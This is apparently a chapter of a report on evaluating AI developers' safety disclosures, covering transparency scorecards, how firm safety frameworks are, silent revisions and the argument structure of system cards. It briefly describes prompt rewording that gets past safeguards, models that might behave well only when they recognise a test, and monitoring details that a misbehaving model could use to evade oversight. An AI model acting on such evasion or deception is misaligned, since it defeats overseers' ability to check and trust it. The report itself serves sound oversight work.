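OpenAI disclosed that it had used the multiple-choice version with a single answer, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Reed and colleagues claim only that the tie could reflect the limits of the easier version. OpenAI did not warn in the o3 report that this format might hide an improvement, though for ProtocolQA it explained clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

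The other reports on the virology test left out different information. Google gave labelled confidence intervals, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but omitted human experts' scores, which the other two included. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues looked up published expert scores for Google's six tests. Gemini had beaten the experts on three, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

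The experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, as Reed and colleagues note in a caption, so the comparison makes Gemini look better than it would if both had taken the same test. The researchers were trying to supply a missing baseline, but the only one they found came from a different version of the test. Because such differences can skew a comparison, STREAM requires developers to report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

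### Scorecards for companies and repositories

STREAM covers a small part of what developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers much more but in less depth. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had 100 indicators: 32 on what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its distribution and use.

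The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also did well. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers prepared six more. All the companies could respond to their scores before publication. A company that prepares its own report knows where its information is and may disclose more to improve its score, so some of the difference in scores could come from which companies prepared their own reports.

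Average scores are hard to compare across editions because the questions change. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology and policy developed, and the researchers designed a new set in early 2025. A company that published the same documents in two different years could score lower the second time because the questions were harder. Comparisons between companies in the same year are safer, but a high total may still reflect openness about data or energy more than openness about dangerous abilities.

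Some raters use software to cover more models. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) first read the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and even licence information under eight. A reader who searches a card for "intended use" and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the developer left that information out.

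More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, and many of those did so superficially. Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring system worth 100 points. For each of 50 models, a program searches the web for information on each item. Three language models label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. (Mamirov and colleagues put the number of items at 23, but their own table lists 36.)

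Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. Because of missing or thin information, the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points (74%) for deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 (62%) for hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 (58%) for child safety. Some of those losses may be harmless, since the sample included vision models and a test for deception makes little sense for a program that only labels photographs.

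In the largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they used existing software to produce an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and where it came from, and to score how complete the list was. The average score was 54.31 out of 100.

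That average makes the records look better documented than they are, because all 97,940 received the full 20 points for required fields, which cover little more than the structure of the record itself. The software also awards up to 20 points for information about the record and the model's purpose, 20 for basic facts such as name and licence, 30 for model-card documentation and 10 for links, then deducts points if important fields are missing. The category averages imply a mean of about 57 points before deductions, so more than a third of those points came from the required fields. The lowest score in the study was 46.6.

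Model-card documentation, which includes known limitations and safety risks, averaged only 19.51%, or about six points out of 30. This figure is more relevant to safety than the total score, but it may be too low because the software can miss information that a developer wrote in ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 records by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the software's scores correctly, so the check could not show whether the software had scored the model cards correctly.

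### Testers, access and internal use

Two developers can describe the same benchmark equally well even if one gave its testers far better access. Staufer and colleagues proposed *audit cards* in 2025 to record such differences. McCaslin and colleagues describe the cards as covering the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and datasets available to the testers, and whether anyone reviewed or recorded their work. An audit card for Corvid-2 might show that outside testers had only three days and could use only the public version, with its safeguards on. STREAM also covers the safeguards, but not every other limit on the testers.

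*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers another format, with a public collection of reported results. Readers can flag a wrong or missing number and supply a source, and the site keeps a history of corrections. This could help with a weakness of PDF reports, where a mistake may keep circulating long after somebody notices it.

STREAM also leaves out two important kinds of test. In *red teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. An *uplift study* measures how much a model helps people with a difficult task by comparing attempts made with and without it. McCaslin and colleagues advise against treating STREAM as sufficient for either. A developer could therefore describe its benchmarks perfectly but say little about the uplift study its decision depended on.

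None of these checklists was designed mainly for models used inside the company that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list for such models with four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, a developer would state whether its models usually work for seconds, hours or days without human direction, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also state whether it had tried to make a model fool its monitoring systems.

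Companies have reason to resist, because details of how they use models could reveal research plans to competitors, and details of monitoring could help a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that companies would still face the embarrassment of telling a regulator about a worrying practice. Even so, the list could make the summaries of internal risk that California already requires more informative, since the state's law specifies their contents in less detail.

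### What a high score can hide

A complete document can come from a company with poor safety practices. xAI scored about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* but received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where it fell from fourth place to seventh. The results are compatible because the *Atlas* measured how much a company documents, while the institute's reviewers also graded areas such as governance, risk assessment and safety research. The ratings are also about seven months apart. A reader who saw only the 80% could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

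A checklist that requires detail can still give credit for explaining why the developer did not do something. Under STREAM, a developer that used a model to grade answers and never checked the grades against anyone else's can get full credit if it says so and briefly explains why. This fits STREAM's purpose, because the reader learns about the weakness. But two reports with the same score can describe very different tests, so the reader has to look at what the reports say as well as their ratings.

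The weights also affect the result. In the *Atlas*, a developer can earn seven points for describing its training data and four for describing the model's architecture, but only one for the results of red teaming. Mamirov and colleagues say their weights give priority to safety, and the safety sections do account for much of the total, but a reader worried about attackers might well give red teaming the most points of the three and training data the fewest. STREAM's equal weights are also a choice, and they make the number of questions in a test count as much as the result that would have changed the developer's mind. The ratings for individual criteria are therefore more useful than the total.

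Different raters may also give different scores. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce this by having five people score two recent reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarifying its wording. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgement unavoidable, even though all three had helped write STREAM and presumably understood its wording better than most raters would. They do not report how often the two analysts disagreed before the group meeting, although STREAM requires developers to report this kind of figure for their own human graders. Companies could object to their ratings, which gives some protection against mistakes, but a company is more likely to complain about a rating that is too low than one that is too high.

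The *Atlas* uses language models as raters, and Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. Three models that agree may share a weakness, such as mistaking a long, confident passage for a detailed one. Mamirov and colleagues argue that a vote among several models makes the score harder to manipulate. Their argument would be more convincing if they had tried to manipulate the score, for example by adding empty but technical-sounding paragraphs to a poor model card and checking whether its score rose.

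As with word counts, developers can learn to write reports that score well. To reduce this risk, McCaslin and colleagues removed items of doubtful value and replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But they also published a three-page template with blanks for developers to fill in. The template saves time and makes reports easier to compare. Most of its blanks require a real number or method, such as a confidence interval, which a developer can't honestly give for a test it never ran.

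Other criteria are easier to satisfy. One covers disagreements about the results. If there were none, the developer can get full credit by saying so and outlining how it would have handled them. For example, it could write, "No notable disagreements arose. Had any arisen, independent experts would have reviewed them and senior leadership would have been informed before release." A careful developer might write this truthfully, but so might a company whose staff had no time to disagree or were afraid to. The passage therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence that the developer was careful, yet it could earn as many points as a frank account of a dispute.

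A developer can wait until it has its results before stating what would falsify its claim, and then choose a limit slightly above its model's score. STREAM therefore requires the developer to state whether it registered its falsification conditions in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. A dated letter to a testing institute would make the limit much harder to move afterwards. The developer could still set the limit too high from the start, but outside experts would then have a specific number to criticise.

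## How firm safety frameworks are and how they are revised

A developer can set limits for itself before it sees any test results, usually in its safety framework. Some of these limits are much harder to escape than others. Suppose the developer of the invented model Corvid-2 writes, "If automatic rewording defeats our safeguards in more than 5% of attempts in a monthly test, the head of security will withdraw Corvid-2 within 48 hours." Anyone who has the test results and knows whether and when Corvid-2 was withdrawn can tell if the developer kept this promise. If the developer had instead written, "We may consider restricting Corvid-2 if the risks become unacceptable," no one could show that it had broken its promise.

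### What makes a commitment firm

Six features make the promise to withdraw Corvid-2 firm: a named trigger (the monthly test), a measurable threshold (5%), a required action (withdrawal), a responsible person (the head of security), a date (within 48 hours) and no open exit. An open exit is wording, such as "where appropriate", that lets the author decide not to act. Each missing feature would give the developer more room to do nothing. For example, it could call a failure rate of 12% tolerable if there were no threshold, or still be preparing the withdrawal a year later if there were no date.

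Few real commitments have all six. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, quotes clauses from the 2026 versions published by Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Microsoft promises that at least every twelve months it will hold an "explicit discussion" of how its framework may need to improve. Meta promises not to release a model externally if tests without safeguards suggest a "high" risk, unless it has "strong additional evidence" that robust safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. xAI says it applies acceptance criteria, with a margin of security, to decide whether each identified risk is acceptable.

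| | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Yes: the calendar | Yes: a test result | Yes: each identified risk |
| Measurable threshold | Yes: twelve months | No: "high" has no number | No |
| Required action | Yes: hold a discussion | Yes: no external release | Partly: make a judgement |
| Responsible person | No | No | No |
| Date | Yes: at least once a year | Yes: before release | No |
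| No open exit | Yes | No: "strong additional evidence" | No: "acceptable" |

Microsoft's clause has five of the six features, but it requires only a meeting. Meta's clause is easier to escape but matters far more, because it governs the release of dangerous models. A reader therefore has to judge separately how hard a promise is to escape and how much it matters. A precise threshold can also be too lax. The previous version of xAI's framework accepted any dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

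A company may define "high" or name the decision-maker on another page, so a reader should search the whole framework before marking a feature as missing.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. These four areas count equally, but the criteria within them have different weights.

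Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it moderately well, with important gaps, gets 50%. *Discretionary language*, which leaves the company free to act or not, scores lower than a firm promise. One researcher first rated three of the four areas and another rated the fourth. Two more then checked all the ratings for consistency. The team published a reason for each of the 780 ratings but no measure of how often the raters disagreed.

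Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Most of these companies could improve a great deal by copying existing practices, since a company that adopted the best one on every criterion would score 54%.

Numerical thresholds, one feature of a firm commitment, are usually missing. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI did better on AI that improves AI. Its threshold is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a numerical threshold for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

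Companies were equally unclear about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive dedicated to these risks, and the median score on that criterion was 0%.

No framework scored above 50% on having a policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI could therefore judge the risks justifiable, and it didn't commit to a shutdown even if they weren't. Final decisions rested with the leadership at OpenAI, and with the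 chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic.

Companies also put off choosing their safeguards. Anthropic promised to develop plans to audit its security, and Google DeepMind promised "iterative and flexible tailoring" of its precautions. Outsiders can't assess a safeguard the developer hasn't chosen. Companies were more definite about protecting models from theft, where the best score was 74%, than about preventing misuse, where it was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow established methods from other industries.

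Several companies made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them without any company breaking its commitments.

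Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they wrote, not on what they did or whether their procedures would work. The standard is deliberately demanding for a young industry, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it manages a third of its risks. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The team disclosed this and published the reasons for its scores, so readers can check them for favouritism.

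### When flexibility is justified

Vague commitments sometimes have a good explanation. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will control a model much more capable than today's, and a company that named one now might later have to either follow an obsolete rule or break its promise. Stelling and colleagues consider this a pragmatic reason for flexibility. They also found the lowest ceiling, 39%, in risk analysis, where the necessary methods may not exist yet. In governance, the ceiling was 75% but the median was only 20%. Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse there, because any company could name a risk officer now.

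The clauses about competitors can also be defended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a serious problem for any company that acts alone, and it is also a reason to have rules that bind all companies.

Detailed promises create legal risks too, and a company with less capable models may find ambitious ones easy to make because it doesn't expect to have to keep them. Stelling and colleagues accept that independent audits could sometimes make up for the lack of a firm public promise by checking what a company actually does. Without audits, a flexible rule is more credible if it names who may depart from it and requires that person to publish the reasons.

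### How companies describe their own revisions

A framework's score can soon go out of date. The two companies that scored best on how often they test their models, Anthropic and Naver, have since dropped the rules that earned those scores. Anthropic's rule was to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every six months of improvements. It replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Naver replaced its rule of testing every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards.

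Zhu wanted to know whether readers could learn of such changes from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, tracing 710 commitments. A change counted as *material* if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the duty is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a paragraph is not.

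Zhu then looked for each change in the company's changelog, blog post or other published account. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and said so in its changelog, so that change was *announced*. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had included an example, a doubling of the rate of progress in 2020–2024, but the new version mentions only "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which tells readers where to look but misleads them about what changed, so Zhu classed the change as *partially announced*. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework made outside evaluation discretionary. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this, so the change was *silent*.

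The *silent revision rate* has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those revisions, 140 were announced, 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The share of silent changes was therefore 64% if partially announced changes are counted as silent (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

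| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
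| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | none |

Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Meta, for example, weakened 11 commitments but added 57. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

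Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than strengthening one. They left out similar shares of both, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings on the lenient measure, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. On the strict measure, which also counts vague mentions, the rates were 70% and 52%. For example, Microsoft's annual discussion used to take place every six months, but the changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California requires a yearly review, so Microsoft seems to have moved down to the legal minimum.

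The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, but some comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for instance, strengthened only two commitments. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe new policies. The result still fits decoupling, because an organisation concerned with appearances would publicise what it adds more than what it loosens.

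A major weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 codes individually. The model then repeated the work three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model coded those 249 again without seeing the earlier answers, which led to 37 more corrections. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50.

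Zhu measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. The two other models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00). On whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, they reached only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

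The re-examination and the corrections that followed cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but moved the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more dependable, although it too depends on how finely Zhu divided the commitments, and it falls to 49% when counted by section of the document. All the models that did the coding came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

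Longer explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet its strict rate was 67%. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, does better, although it doesn't show which edits matter. Zhu traced one in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision omitted or only partly announced two of them.

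California requires companies to justify a material change to their safety framework, and Europe's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can do both without listing every promise it altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's act took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the act made a difference.

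### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most disputed revision concerns when Anthropic would stop building more powerful models. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. That clause did not mention competitors, but elsewhere the policy allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

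Version 2.0, from October 2024, softened this. If a model needed stricter protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account and classed it as silent.

Version 2.2 still contained a firm rule about training. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required the stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that standard in place and established that the standard was sufficient. The rule specifies a trigger, a threshold based on comparison with a known model, a required action and a condition for ending the pause, but not who is responsible.

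Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Under this version, Anthropic would delay development and deployment "as needed" if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but Anthropic could end it earlier if it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

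The new clause is broader because it covers deployment as well as training, and catastrophic risk as a whole rather than one security standard. But it is much easier to avoid, because "significant lead" has no numerical definition and Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead. A company in a close race might never have to apply the clause.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. In a passage that Zhu quotes, it said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

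In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional. The commenter said that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, it could have written that from the start.

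The critics are mostly right about the old text, which made an exception for extreme emergencies but not for ordinary competition. However, Anthropic could always amend the policy. A company that can rewrite its framework alone can drop any commitment in it, no matter how firmly it is worded. California's act still allows this and gives the company up to 30 days after a change to publish the new text and its reasons.

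Anthropic did explain this change. Stelling and colleagues cite it as a more transparent revision, and Zhu classed the loss of the pause as announced. The softening in 2024 was not announced. Critics who object only to announced changes may unintentionally encourage companies to announce less. Even the long account of version 3.0 left out some changes, such as the end of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

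Later revisions have strengthened outside checks. According to Anthropic's version history, version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute also judged frameworks in its AI Safety Index of summer 2026, the fourth edition and apparently the latest. Seven experts in AI and AI governance graded nine companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks, and explained their grades. The institute gave them evidence gathered up to 3 June from public sources and a company survey, which they could weigh as they liked. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential,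 so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− although neither has published a framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no frameworks either, failed. No company did better than a C+ overall. (OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text.)

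The panel found that the published frameworks rarely had numerical thresholds and that independent oversight was weak. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the company's safety advisers. Reviewers also wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from earlier commitments to pause. One said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

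These findings match those of Stelling and colleagues, but the two assessments are not fully independent. The index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this area, though the panel did its own grading. The panel ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. Anthropic's 34% and its B− are not directly comparable because they come from different scales and different versions of its policy.

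The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. That indicator affects the overall grade, not the grade for frameworks. Some panel members are also campaigners, including the head of Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation. A reader who doesn't share their view of the danger might grade the same frameworks more generously, but can still check whether a framework has numerical thresholds and who can overrule the safety advisers.

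## Tracing safety claims to their evidence

A threshold in a safety framework has no effect until somebody decides whether a model has crossed it. Usually the developer decides, then reports that the model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. To check such a claim, a reader has to find the evidence and work out how it is meant to support the claim. Developers often publish the evidence and the conclusion without explaining how one supports the other.

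### Claim, grounds and warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The *claim* is the conclusion the author wants people to accept. The *grounds* are the facts offered to support it. The *warrant* is the rule that links the grounds to the claim, and authors often don't state it.

Suppose the developer of the invented model Corvid-2 writes, "Corvid-2 is of little use to criminals who want malicious software, because it refused 380 of 400 requests for it." The grounds are the 380 refusals. The unstated warrant is that criminals will ask in roughly the same way as the testers and give up when the model refuses. In the second round of tests, rewording got past the safeguards on 260 of the 400 requests. The grounds still hold, because Corvid-2 did refuse 380 requests in the first round, but the second-round result undermines the warrant.

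Toulmin described three further parts. *Backing* is evidence for the warrant, such as a study of how criminals word their requests. A *qualifier*, such as "probably", shows how strongly the author holds the claim. A *rebuttal* states when the claim would fail, such as "unless attackers reword their requests". A falsification condition is a rebuttal that the author states precisely in advance.

A reader can apply this to any model report by writing the claim as one sentence, listing the results offered for it, and then completing the sentence "These results support the claim only if ...". The words that complete it are the warrant, and the reader can then look for its backing.

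### Safety cases

In 2000, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield defined a *safety case* as documented evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous machinery, and researchers began adapting them to advanced AI in 2024.

Most arguments for the safety of an AI model take one of two forms. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, then tests it on tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack. If the model fails these tasks, it presumably could not carry out the attack. In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model may have the ability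 but claims that filters, access controls and security will stop people from misusing it.

Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone looks hard for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Rae and Alexander described a similar problem, which they called probative blindness. Someone who starts from the claim and collects support for it may never ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

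In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked of Anthropic's Claude 4 system card whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model were deceptive and had harmful aims. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but little of that doubt came from the card. A deceptive model that recognised the tests could have behaved well in them, so good behaviour was about as likely from a deceptive model as from a safe one (a likelihood ratio near 1). To count as evidence of safety, the test results needed a missing premise, that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

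### The argument in the GPT-5 system card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues reconstructed the argument of the entire system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators, one experienced in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the card's claims. A third expert, who works on safety-critical systems, helped them resolve their disagreements in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks. They found 74 claims in roughly 60 pages.

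OpenAI did not list the requirements that GPT-5 had to meet, so the team worked backwards from each claim to what OpenAI seemed to be trying to achieve. This produced 22 requirements, with very different numbers of claims supporting each. The requirement about chemical and biological abilities had 29 supporting claims, 39% of the total. Two others, that GPT-5 should work in many languages and that "GPT-5 shall be fair", had one claim each.

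OpenAI supported the claim that GPT-5 is fair by testing the model for bias. The evidence is GPT-5's score on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. OpenAI did not define fairness or say which kinds of unfairness it meant. The score supports the claim only if a model that avoids the stereotypes in BBQ also treats people fairly elsewhere. Khuu and colleagues point to research showing that the benchmark needed new questions to cover social biases specific to Korea, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

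OpenAI could fairly reply that it reported a BBQ score and never wrote that GPT-5 was fair. The researchers, not OpenAI, worded the requirement. But if OpenAI claimed only a score, it told readers very little about whether the model is fair.

The argument about chemical and biological abilities has many more parts. Khuu and colleagues drew it as a diagram with separate branches for chemistry and biology, although OpenAI had discussed them together. Both branches rely on the same safeguards. The biological branch also has three lines of evidence about how much the model helps people with biology, while the chemical branch has only a single assessment against a threshold. Half of the evidence in the diagram concerns the safeguards, so if they failed, the argument for chemistry would have hardly any support left.

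One link in the biological branch is especially weak. The strategy is to evaluate how much the model helps expert users, and the evidence for it is that OpenAI has a specific model for trusted experts. Having such a model may show that OpenAI has thought about experts, but not how much help they get.

Seven claims each support conclusions about the same eight requirements, including those on resistance to attack, personal data and violent plans, so a reader who finds a flaw in one of these claims has to reconsider all eight conclusions. Elsewhere there is no evidence to trace. OpenAI promised further research into users who become emotionally dependent on the model, but did not report how GPT-5 behaves with them now. The subject became urgent later that month, when a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

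A conclusion in the diagrams counts as supported when there is any evidence beneath it, so the argument for fairness counts as complete. The method finds missing evidence, but a person still has to judge the quality of the evidence that is there.

The requirements also depend on who infers them. One reads "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as a danger to track. Another requires "little to no" chemical or biological capability, although OpenAI was by then treating its strongest models as possibly dangerous in biology. Khuu and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed before the meetings, and they studied only one card in depth. But they published every claim with its original wording, so another team could repeat the exercise.

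### High scores and reassuring conclusions

In several reports from 2025, developers published high scores on tests of dangerous abilities and concluded that the models were safe enough, without explaining why.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its "high" threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was close to its limit, and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. Many readers would have concluded that o3 had crossed the threshold. A reasonable warrant for OpenAI's conclusion that it hadn't is that someone who can answer written questions may still fail in a laboratory, but OpenAI didn't state this warrant or offer backing for it.

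Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. The only results Google published were from six multiple-choice tests, and scores on such tests don't show which stages a model could help with.

Arguments about hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what share would be sufficient. Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in Claude Opus 4 while reporting that it generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on.

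A low score supports a safety claim only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods for doing this, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google raised its own result on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all switched to arguing that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities but that safeguards would prevent misuse. To support this argument, the companies have to show that extremists can neither get dangerous answers from the online service nor steal the model's weights and run it themselves.

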